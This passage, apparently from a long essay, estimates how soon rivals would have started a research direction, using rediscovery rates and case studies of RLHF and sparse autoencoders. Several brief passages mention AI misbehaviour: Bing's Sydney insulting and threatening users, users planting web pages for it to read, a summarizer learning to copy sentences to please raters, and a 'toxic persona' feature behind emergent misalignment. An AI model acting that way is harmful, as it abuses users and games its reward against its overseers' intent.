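Hill and Stein provide a second check because they also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet made a deposit when a rival's structure came out. In the sample that covers both stages, teams were beaten 1,778 times before making a deposit and 979 times after. Scaling up the 2.9% to include the earlier stage gives a risk of about 8% between data collection and publication, a period of roughly 14 to 30 months. This corresponds to λ between 0.03 and 0.07, and the true value is probably higher, because teams that abandoned their work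 before making a deposit do not appear in the data. The two ranges meet at around 0.06 or 0.07, at least twice Clancy's figure. The study of new terms needs a similar correction. After a term first appears, an average of half a year remains for a second paper to appear in the same calendar year, so 2–3% in that time means about 4–6% a year.

By these standards an idea with λ = 0.03 is fairly ordinary, while λ = 0.5 is far above the average rate in any of the studies. But extending a rate measured over months to 20 years is risky. Several teams may start on a protein because a new technique has just made it possible to study, and the rate may fall once they finish because nobody is left to try. The rate can also rise. If λ grows as fast as AI safety, at around 20% a year, it will double in about four years.

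An average rate can also hide large differences between ideas. Suppose every idea has a 2.5% chance of rediscovery each year. After 20 years, 60% of ideas have still not been rediscovered. Suppose instead that one idea in twenty has a 50% chance each year and the others have none. The average chance in the first year is still 2.5%, but after 20 years 95% of ideas have not been rediscovered. Studies that cover a year or less cannot distinguish these two cases. In the second case, a founder's impact depends almost entirely on which kind of idea they pick.

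### Which ideas attract rivals

The evidence suggests that scientists compete more over ideas they expect to be important. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they started, such as the number of existing papers on the protein. Structures in the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those in the 10th percentile, an increase of 60%. In a survey experiment covering several fields, researchers also expected more competition when a project's description made it sound more promising.

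Other studies have found similar results. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even among those who had published the same number of papers. Valuable patents are more likely than others to block a later application. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group.

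Clancy suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year. At that rate, only 12% of such ideas would go 20 years without being rediscovered. A 60% increase would raise a rate of 2–3% to only 3–5%, though some topics, such as the most popular proteins, draw far more attention than that.

He concludes that science would take much the same broad course without any particular researcher, but that the details depend much more on individuals. The greatest risk is to ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them and much is lost if nobody does. A founder therefore can't easily claim both that everyone could see the direction was important and that nobody else would have started it. Evidence that colleagues and funders were unimpressed at first supports a low λ, while widespread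 early enthusiasm suggests a higher one. This is hard to apply when choosing a direction today, because most ideas that look unimportant really are.

Crowding can also lower the quality of research. The structures with the highest predicted importance took over two months less to complete than those with the lowest, and their measured quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein compared university and industry scientists with publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker in those groups, which suggests that competition is a cause. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment.

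### Communities cut off from each other

Kevin Kelly observes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving a discovery was inevitable would require rerunning history. Wars and closed borders have created slightly similar conditions, because scientists on each side continued from the same starting point with little news of the other side's work.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the two sides largely stopped meeting at conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They then translated paper titles into English and compared each one with the five most similar titles from its own country, from allied countries and from the enemy. Before 1914, papers were about as similar to enemy papers as to papers from home. Their similarity to enemy papers then fell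 every year until the war ended. It stopped falling once journals arrived again, but did not fully recover.

If existing knowledge alone determined what scientists did next, the two sides should have worked on more similar topics. Their divergence suggests that many topics spread from one group to another and would not have arisen separately within four years. However, titles show what people worked on, not what they found, and wartime needs may also have contributed to the divergence.

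The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe the school that the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov built in Moscow from the 1930s onward. His student Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem that David Hilbert had posed and started a new field, symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than expected for the size of their community. This is some of the best evidence about whole directions because it concerns lines of work that many people pursued for decades. It suggests that a direction can depend on particular founders even when thousands of capable people work elsewhere in the same discipline.

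Individual results also failed to pass between Soviet and American researchers. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply after the isolation ended.

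Yet Borjas and Doran found little change in the total number of mathematics papers or in citations to them. If most Soviet discoveries had been new to Americans, we might expect a larger effect. Clancy suggests that either the most important ideas had crossed the border anyway or both sides had found them. He proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart. If half of them had one within 20 years, λ would be about 0.035. That figure would still be too low for estimating a founder's impact, because it would leave out rivals on the founder's own side, such as others in Moscow who might have started Kolmogorov's work without him.

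### Singletons and the Mendel objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued that people who want counterfactual impact should learn from discoveries that nobody else was close to making, and he asked readers of an online forum for examples. He began with Claude Shannon's information theory, Albert Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on the germ theory of disease. For each, he considered how long the prerequisites had been available. The closest work to Shannon's was 20 years old and lacked the central ideas, and people had noticed that mould could kill bacteria 30 years before anyone developed penicillin as a medicine.

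A long wait before a discovery is weak evidence of a low rate. If one person makes a discovery 20 years after it first becomes possible, the best estimate of the rate is 1/20, or 0.05 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.18. Choosing examples because the wait was long also biases the estimate downward. Neither a list of multiples nor a list of singletons shows how many discoveries were of the other kind.

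It is also difficult to say when a discovery became possible. Einstein thought that special relativity was ripe for discovery by 1905, when he published it, and that other physicists had already come close. General relativity is a better candidate for a discovery that depended on him. David Hilbert reached its final equations at nearly the same time, but he was building on ideas that Einstein had been developing for years. If a rival's result depends on the founder's earlier work, it isn't evidence that the direction would have started without the founder.

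One reader's reply to Wentworth used the case of Mendel to argue that we can be surest nobody else was close to a discovery when the world ignores it and others still fail to find it for a long time. Nobody else found Mendel's laws for 35 years, but hardly anyone used them during that time either. Three botanists found the laws again in 1900, so genetics could have begun then without Mendel. Although he was decades early, he may have sped up the field by close to no time in practice.

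The objection leaves open the possibility that some singletons matter. Scientists took up Shannon's theory quickly, and if nobody else was close, he brought a whole field forward by years. But the quick uptake also left rivals no chance to find the theory independently, so we cannot check whether anyone was close. The singletons we can confirm tend to be those that changed little, and for the influential ones we have to infer what would have happened without them. A founder's claim that nobody else was close may therefore be right, but we can rarely confirm it from the history of the field.

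Merton also sees some value in rivals, because a discovery has to reach people before it can influence a science, and it is more likely to reach them if several people announce it independently. An original founder may therefore face a longer adoption lag than one whose idea others are already considering, and should plan to spend more effort persuading people.

Mendel's case also shows how badly a constant λ can fit. If the rate had been one rediscovery per 35 years throughout, the chance of at least two more botanists rediscovering the laws within a year of the first would have been about one in 2,500. The rate had evidently risen sharply by 1900. A direction that nobody has worked on for decades can become obvious within a few years, so a founder should ask what has recently changed.

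### Counting parallels before disclosure

The most direct approach for a founder is to count how many similar directions were also started independently by someone else. Publication causes a problem here too, because once a discovery is widely known, the people best able to make it have no reason to do so again. A direction with no independent second founder may therefore be one that nobody else would have started, or one that somebody else would have started a month after the announcement.

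Only the time before disclosure is informative, then. For each direction in a sample, take the window w from the date when the first team started to the date when others could learn of the idea. With a constant rate, the expected number of independent starts in that window is λw, and over the whole sample it is λ times the sum of the windows. Setting this equal to the number of parallels observed, K, gives the estimator

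λ = K / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In an invented example, ten directions each remained private for half a year, giving five years of observation in total. If two of them had an independent parallel that began before disclosure, λ = 2/5 = 0.4 a year, which means a 33% chance of a parallel beginning within a year and an average wait of two and a half years. Strictly, λ is the rate while nobody else has started, so a direction's observation time should end when its first parallel begins. If both parallels began halfway through the private period, the total falls to 4.5 years and λ rises to 0.44.

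With only two events in five years, the 95% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.05 to 1.4, so the expected wait for someone else to have the idea could be anywhere from months to decades. With three years until the deadline, founding the direction could bring it forward by anywhere from 0.7 to 2.8 years. Even if the sample had contained no parallels, λ could still be as high as 0.6.

A single direction gives much less information. Suppose a founder thinks an idea is equally likely to be obscure (λ = 0.03) or obvious (λ = 0.5), works on it privately for six months and hears of no rival. This would happen 98.5% of the time with an obscure idea, but also 78% of the time with an obvious one, so the chance that the idea is obscure rises only from 50% to 56%. Finding a rival would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance that the idea is obvious from 50% to 94%.

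The result also depends on how the cases are collected. The sample should be chosen before anyone checks for parallels, since directions with well-known priority disputes come to mind first. The disclosure date should be when potential rivals could first have heard of the idea. In AI safety, where researchers circulate drafts and talk to each other, this may be months before a paper appears. A window that includes those months would wrongly count people who got the idea from the founder.

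Estimates of λ based only on published papers can also be too low, because teams that drop their work when they see the announcement often leave no public record. The protein database largely avoids this problem for finished structures, because a losing team's deposit remains visible even if the team never publishes. For AI safety directions, one would have to ask people what they were working on at the time, and preferably check dated notes or grant applications, because people easily overestimate in hindsight how close they were to an idea.

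### From single findings to whole directions

Almost all of these rates concern single findings, such as one protein structure or one patent. A research direction is broader, and researchers may be able to start it in many ways. The Technium, Kelly's site, illustrates the difference with the light bulb. Some kind of electric light bulb was inevitable, even though Edison's version, with its carbonized bamboo filament, was not. Historians have listed 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison did. An estimate that counted only inventors who would have chosen bamboo would greatly overstate how long the world would have waited for electric light without Edison.

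If any of several findings could start a direction, and different people are likely to make them, their rates add. Ten such findings with λ = 0.03 each give the direction a rate of 0.3. The chance that nobody starts it within 20 years falls from 55% with one finding to 0.2% with ten. Adding the rates would overstate the total if the same few researchers were responsible for all ten, because they can't pursue every idea at once.

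But a finding does not always lead to a research direction. People noticed the effect of mould on bacteria before penicillin, but did not turn it into a programme of medical research. If only one in three rivals who made one of the ten findings built a direction around it, the rate would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 a year. The average wait would then be ten years, compared with 33 for a particular finding. The starting points to count and the share of rivals who would have followed through depend on the people and institutions in the field at the time.

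## Two AI safety cases: human feedback training and sparse autoencoders

To estimate how soon someone else would have started a research direction, we have to look at who was doing related work at the time. Two directions in AI safety have enough history for this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, and sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Both directions had precursors, and in both, separate groups published similar work within a few months of each other.

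### From TAMER to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and adjusts itself toward whatever earns a high reward. RLHF learns the reward from people's choices. People look at two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Developers then train the original model to get high scores from the reward model, which can score millions of outputs after people have judged only thousands. Because the scores are reliable only for outputs similar to those people have judged, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, training maximizes r − β log(π/ρ), where r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the output, and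 β sets the strength of the penalty.

Most of these parts existed by 2012. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. In TAMER, a person watches an agent and scores its behaviour, and the agent learns to predict the scores and picks the action with the highest predicted score. Akrour and colleagues had agents learn from people's rankings of whole attempts at a task, and Wilson and colleagues designed a method based on comparisons of short clips. These systems handled small problems, often with features the researchers had chosen by hand.

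In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that their main contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep neural networks. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, and 30 minutes to five hours of their time was enough for agents to learn most of a set of Atari games and simulated robotics tasks. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour nobody had an obvious formula for.

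Three months later, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) also combined human feedback with deep learning. The team, which included Stone, worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas at Austin. With 15 minutes of feedback, their agent learned to play Atari bowling better than people. They cite the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but their method extends TAMER, and they probably began before June 2017, since they had to design the system and run experiments with human trainers. This is good evidence that somebody would have brought human feedback to deep learning at about that time anyway.

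It would have been a different version, though. Deep TAMER learned in real time from a single trainer's scores, and its agent always took the action with the highest predicted score instead of working toward later rewards. Warnell and colleagues wanted to train robots quickly on ordinary laptops, whereas Christiano wanted a first step toward supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge, for which language mattered most.

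*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early language model. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote positive or descriptive continuations of a story that people preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, where models trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because the people judging the summaries used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

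Two groups also applied human feedback to language models at about the same time. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI cite a 2019 paper by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent work. Böhm's group also learned a reward from human ratings of summaries and optimized it with reinforcement learning, but studied one dataset in more detail, while Ziegler's group used larger models and more tasks. The 2017 paper had been public for two years by then, so it may have influenced Böhm's group. Ziegler's group also drew on earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues for the penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

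In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to make a model OpenAI could sell. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of the finished model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT was over 100 times smaller. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained for conversation in much the same way.

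### The dispute over ChatGPT

Some people in AI safety thought RLHF research had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable. Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a January 2023 Alignment Forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano 2023). He argued that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that cruder methods, such as imitating good answers, would have worked nearly as well commercially in the meantime. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

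Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion in extra AI investment and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. He also argued that no other company focused on AI capabilities had built its own RLHF system by then, though he excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

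The two came closer once they compared assumptions. Habryka assumed total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines by 1–4 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward human-level AI. Including a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, he estimated 8–16 weeks.

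Both ranges estimate the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not of starting RLHF research five years earlier. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's range implies that RLHF's share is 4–8 weeks. The founders' impact would be that large only if nobody else would have developed RLHF, or an adequate substitute, by late 2022.

### Whether the claimed effects can add up

Christiano's first objection to the $10 billion figure was that claims of this kind would add up to far more than total investment. One could make similar claims for OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, or the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models). He wrote that these sources together should explain 100% of the variation in investment, not 100,000%.

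Another commenter answered that counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total, as when two co-founders are both necessary. So a sum above 100% doesn't show that any single claim is wrong.

Christiano then pointed out a second flaw in his own objection. If 100 independent causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, their effects partly cancel, so the typical total swing is √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion rather than the full $1,000 billion. Habryka had assumed that yearly investment could easily vary by 50%, or $100–250 billion. A $10 billion effect from ChatGPT would then explain at most 1% of the variance, much less than the 8–20% of the variation due to products that Habryka had been defending.

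So the adding-up argument doesn't rule out $10 billion. Christiano's point about timing is stronger. He thought people were underestimating language models and would have noticed their mistake by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, so it would be better to ask how much investment came earlier, and by how long. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would otherwise have had the same effect, the release of ChatGPT added only about $3 billion. But OpenAI also used RLHF for GPT-4, so even if the release of ChatGPT was replaceable, RLHF may not have been.

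### The nearest substitute

The effect of RLHF on ChatGPT depends on what OpenAI would have used instead. Ouyang and colleagues tested several candidates against the largest InstructGPT model:

| Alternative | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without further training | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples of good answers in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate the contractors' answers | 73% |
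| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

A result of 50% would mean no difference. RLHF scores 35 points above that against untuned GPT-3 but only 23 points above it against imitation, so about a third of the apparent benefit disappears when imitation is the baseline. The remaining benefit is still sizeable, which makes Christiano's "nearly as well" look too strong for the models of early 2022.

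The commenters preferred to compare two later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly and the second with full RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. One person who used OpenAI's models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Matthew Barnett had the opposite experience. The older model did poorly in his informal conversation tests, and he found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Ajeya Cotra thought ChatGPT caught on mainly because it was free and easy to use.

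Text-davinci-002 is a flawed baseline for estimating a founder's impact because it came from the same research direction as RLHF. It also learned from human ratings of a model's own answers, and one commenter noted that some people count this as RLHF. Its training method is a substitute for the reinforcement learning step, but if nobody had worked on learning from human judgments, OpenAI might not have had text-davinci-002 either. The imitation model and the public task collections are better stand-ins for a world without the research direction.

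Habryka found what looked like a real test in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. Habryka argued that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and that the resulting product was not commercially viable. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

The evidence for this was thin. Habryka relied on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained the model, and nobody in the discussion had better information. Another commenter noticed that Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through full RLHF. That suggests Microsoft had done the training badly, whatever the method. Sydney could also search the web, and users deliberately planted pages for it to find. Microsoft's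 first remedy was to limit conversations to five turns, a much cruder measure than RLHF. This reduced the bad behaviour but made the product less useful.

Sydney shows why average preferences are an incomplete test. Two models can do equally well on ordinary requests while one fails much more often when people try to provoke it, and a large company may care most about those failures. Habryka expected RLHF to have its biggest advantage in preventing them, because developers can use it to discourage particular kinds of answer. The comparison by Ouyang and colleagues used ordinary customer requests, so it probably understates this advantage. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same base model both ways and have hostile users test both versions.

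### Whether DeepMind counts as independent

Habryka's claim that no other company had an RLHF system was wrong. Before ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind had published two models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. It published GopherCite, which supports its answers with quotations, in March 2022 and the chatbot Sparrow that September.

But DeepMind was hardly an independent rival. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked there. The paper's conference version also lists Tom Brown at Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory at the time. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, later moved to DeepMind and worked on both GopherCite and Sparrow. DeepMind's models show that RLHF spread easily between companies, but they provide little evidence about what DeepMind would have done without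 the 2017 paper.

The same links weaken Habryka's argument. Only a handful of organizations could train very large language models before 2022, and the leading ones either had staff on the 2017 paper or had hired people from OpenAI. Almost no unconnected companies could build such a system, so the fact that none did is weak evidence that RLHF depended on its founders. Habryka counted a year and a half from GPT-3 to ChatGPT without an independent rival, but the gap was two and a half years. Even if several unconnected companies had been able to compete, the absence of a rival in that time would be compatible with a rediscovery rate as high as 1.2 a year, or an average wait of ten months.

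Unconnected groups did work on the same practical problem of getting language models to do what users ask. FLAN, from researchers at Google, and T0, from an open collaboration, both appeared in 2021, before InstructGPT. Both teams trained language models to follow instructions by giving them many existing tasks phrased as instructions. This method needed no new human judgments, and once it had reached its limits, the teams would have had commercial reasons to look for a better one. Christiano had talked to many people at OpenAI before he began, and he thought it "never remotely plausible" that nobody would try reinforcement learning on language models.

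The answer therefore depends on the stage. For small experiments, Deep TAMER and the work on summaries suggest that other researchers were level with the founders or months behind. For large language models, there was no independent parallel work, and the closest unconnected work used a weaker substitute. The founders' work probably brought RLHF to products earlier, perhaps by a year or two, but the history does not allow a precise figure.

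### When an early start comes too early

One commenter argued to Christiano that the work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering.

Christiano's defence is consistent if the benefits came before the harm. If a rival would have had RLHF ready by 2021, ChatGPT would have come out at the same time, and the founders would have given safety researchers four extra years to build on RLHF. Christiano hoped for this because he regarded RLHF as a basic solution needed before work on harder problems, such as supervising models whose answers are too difficult for people to check.

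But Christiano also named the argument against his impact that he found most convincing. Most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF went poorly with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work with smaller models. Christiano had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, to become interesting with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude in model size.

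This concession can change the estimate more than any dispute about rivals. If nobody could build much on RLHF until five years after it began, the founders' lead is valuable only if it lasts that long. The chance that nobody else would have started within five years is 61% at a rediscovery rate of 0.1 a year and 8% at a rate of 0.5. The early years still had some value because the team gained engineering experience and built tools for training large models. It still helps a founder to estimate when the next step will become possible, since any lead before then may count for little.

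### Sparse autoencoders

The second case is more recent and has a clearer sequence of dates. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and academic citations. This is probably because of superposition, in which each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those patterns.

It is a small network that takes a snapshot x of the model's activity, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds the snapshot from the list as closely as it can. Training minimizes

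‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt snapshot and α sets the cost of using features. The first term rewards accuracy. The second keeps most features at zero, so that each snapshot is a combination of a few features. If the method works, a person can look at the texts that activate one feature and see what they have in common.

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding in 1996 to explain how the brain might represent images. Olshausen also co-wrote the closest early precursor, *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning* (Yun et al., 2021). *Transformer Visualization* broke down the internal activity of the language model BERT into combinations of a few features, some of which matched particular word meanings or sentence patterns. It used a related technique without an autoencoder, and few safety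 researchers took it up.

In September 2022, Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed superposition in very small networks and suggested this kind of sparse decomposition as one way to undo it. Three months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the company Conjecture. Their autoencoders recovered the known features of artificial data, and the report included early results from a small language model.

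Two papers then appeared 19 days apart. On 15 September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in which they applied the method to small open models. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They broke a layer of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

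### How independent the two papers were

Judging by the dates alone, each paper seems to have brought the method forward by less than three weeks. But the groups were linked, which makes this a less clear case of independent discovery than the dates suggest. Lee Sharkey, who led the 2022 report and had since co-founded Apollo Research, also worked on the September paper, so that paper continued a project that had been public for nine months. Anthropic's team could have read the report while running its own experiments. Both groups were also responding to Anthropic's paper on superposition, and several people, including Chris Olah, worked on both Anthropic papers.

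The two groups probably ran their experiments independently but did not arrive at the problem or the general approach independently. How much this matters depends on whose impact we are estimating. Anthropic is a good rival for estimating the impact of Cunningham's group, because its team had suggested the approach a year earlier and was likely to try it whatever outsiders did. If the 2022 report did not influence Anthropic, Sharkey's early start brought the method forward by almost ten months, the time between the report and Anthropic's paper. If the report encouraged Anthropic to use autoencoders, the gain was larger, because Anthropic would have taken longer without it.

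The outside group is weaker evidence that Anthropic's team was replaceable, because without *Toy Models of Superposition*, Sharkey and colleagues might have worked on something else. Anthropic also brought the direction money and attention. In May 2024 it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 in June, and Google DeepMind released hundreds of autoencoders for its open Gemma models in August. These teams clearly had the skills to do the work, but they started after the 2023 papers, so their work shows how fast people adopted the method and is little evidence of how soon they would have invented it.

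### What a disappointing method does to the estimate

By 2025 the method looked less promising. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognizing harmful requests from a model's internal activity. Linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples and that researchers had used for years, did better than autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team lowered the priority of research on improving sparse autoencoders.

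The result is strong evidence about this use, because a detector that fails on new kinds of request is of little help to a company. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because researchers can only train a probe if they already know what they are looking for and have examples of it, while an autoencoder can find something nobody had thought to label. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an autoencoder to study emergent misalignment and found a "toxic persona" feature that helped to control the behaviour.

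By the start of 2026, sparse autoencoders were one tool among several. Google DeepMind released a new set for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, although its team had by then shifted to using whichever method best solved a given problem. Anthropic still used features when examining its models before release. Few researchers still expected the method to fully explain a model's internal computation, a prospect that had been much of its appeal in 2023.

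This matters more for the founders' impact than whether they were ten months or three weeks ahead. A ten-month lead on a method that does a tenth of the good people hoped for is worth as much as a one-month lead on a method that does all of it. Starting early recovers some of the lost value because researchers learn sooner that the method is disappointing. If sparse autoencoders had arrived a year later, the negative results might have arrived a year later too, and researchers would have taken longer to move on. But a popular new method can draw people away from better work, so a full estimate would subtract what the many researchers who joined in 2024 would have achieved elsewhere.

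### A procedure for checking independence

In both cases, a simple count of similar papers would have been misleading. The following steps give a better estimate of how soon somebody else would have started:

1. List the precursors, and write down what each one lacked. RLHF lacked only scale by 2012, so the relevant rivals in 2017 were people who knew both human feedback and deep learning.
2. Date the parallels by when the work began, and find out when the rivals could first have heard of the founder's idea. Christiano first wrote about his approach in 2015, two years before the paper. Sharkey's report was public nine months before the papers of autumn 2023.
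3. Look for shared staff and ideas. Author lists, job moves, acknowledgements and citations reveal many of the links, and asking the people involved may reveal more. Then estimate the probability that each rival would have done the work if the founder had not.
4. Name the nearest substitute that does not itself come from the direction, and compare the two on the use that matters. Imitation came fairly close to RLHF on ordinary requests but may do worse with hostile users. Linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting a known problem but cannot search for an unknown one.

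The probabilities from the third step can replace whole numbers when counting parallels to estimate λ. For the main parallels here, they might look like this:

| Parallel | Compared with | Links | Chance it would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER, by Warnell and colleagues | The 2017 RLHF paper | Cites the paper, but extends TAMER | 80% |
| Summaries, by Böhm and colleagues | OpenAI's first RLHF language models | Came two years after the 2017 paper | 50% |
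| DeepMind's Sparrow | ChatGPT | Shared staff | 20% |
| Anthropic's autoencoders | The 2022 report by Sharkey and colleagues | Could have read the report, but had suggested the approach first | 80% |

The percentages are rough judgments, and interviewing the researchers could improve them. On these figures, the three RLHF parallels count as 1.5 instead of three, which would halve an estimate of λ based on them. The parallels also belong to different stages, so a founder interested in large-scale use should count only Sparrow, as a fifth of a parallel.

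## How replaceable founders and early staff are

A founder or a member of their team could be replaced by another individual as well as by a rival group, since somebody else may take a post that one person turns down. The careers charity 80,000 Hours emphasized this in its early years, using the example of a surgeon whose post another surgeon would have filled. It sometimes even suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero.

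Benjamin Todd corrected this in 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. Todd still held that the surgeon's impact is smaller than it looks, but argued that nobody had shown it was much smaller. If the best candidate declines, the employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. The runner-up may also be a good deal worse, since organizations often report that they struggle to hire. If the best candidate accepts, the runner-up is free to do good elsewhere.

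All of this fits in one formula. Suppose someone would produce a in the job and the runner-up would produce b. If displaced, the runner-up would produce c elsewhere. The employer would hire the runner-up with probability p, and otherwise nobody. Then

Impact of taking the job = a − p(b − c)

With the invented values a = 1, b = 0.8, c = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the impact is 0.79. Using the simple argument, we would get only a − b, which is 0.2. In both cases, we still have to subtract the value of what the person would have done instead of taking the job.

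Todd apologized for the simple version because it may have put people off jobs at effective organizations, including 80,000 Hours. The post advises candidates to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, which is a direct way to estimate p.

The answer depends on how the employer hires. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that some firms take everyone who meets their standard. The trading firm Jane Street was expanding as fast as it could find capable people, so a new employee there took nobody's place. At the other extreme, an employer has a fixed number of posts and fills them all. Most labor markets lie in between. In the textbook model, one more worker entering a field raises the number of people employed in it by

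e_d / (e_s + e_d)

where e_d and e_s measure how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. Todd, commenting on Kuhn's post, put the figure at 0.2 to 0.8. That range covers employers who respond anywhere from a quarter as strongly as workers to four times as strongly. Another commenter doubted that even Jane Street's standard is really fixed, because firms raise the bar as good people crowd into an industry. An AI safety organization with more money than suitable applicants is close to Jane Street's position, while one with a grant for exactly three posts is near the other extreme.

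### Following the chain of replacements

The formula above stops at the runner-up. But the runner-up may already have a job, which somebody else then fills, and that person may leave a job too. People deal with this chain in four ways:

| View | Impact of taking a job |
|---|---|
| Naive | What the person produces in it |
| Single comparison | What the person produces, minus what their immediate substitute would have produced |
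| Replacement | What the person produces, minus what the replacement-level person would have produced |
| Whole world | What everyone produces if the person takes the job, minus what everyone produces if they don't |

The whole-world view is the definition of counterfactual impact. Nobody can apply it exactly, because it requires knowing what everybody would do, so the other three views serve as shortcuts. The replacement view comes from baseball, where analysts compare a player with the substitute a team would call up. In a career, the replacement-level person is someone only just good enough to get a job in the field.

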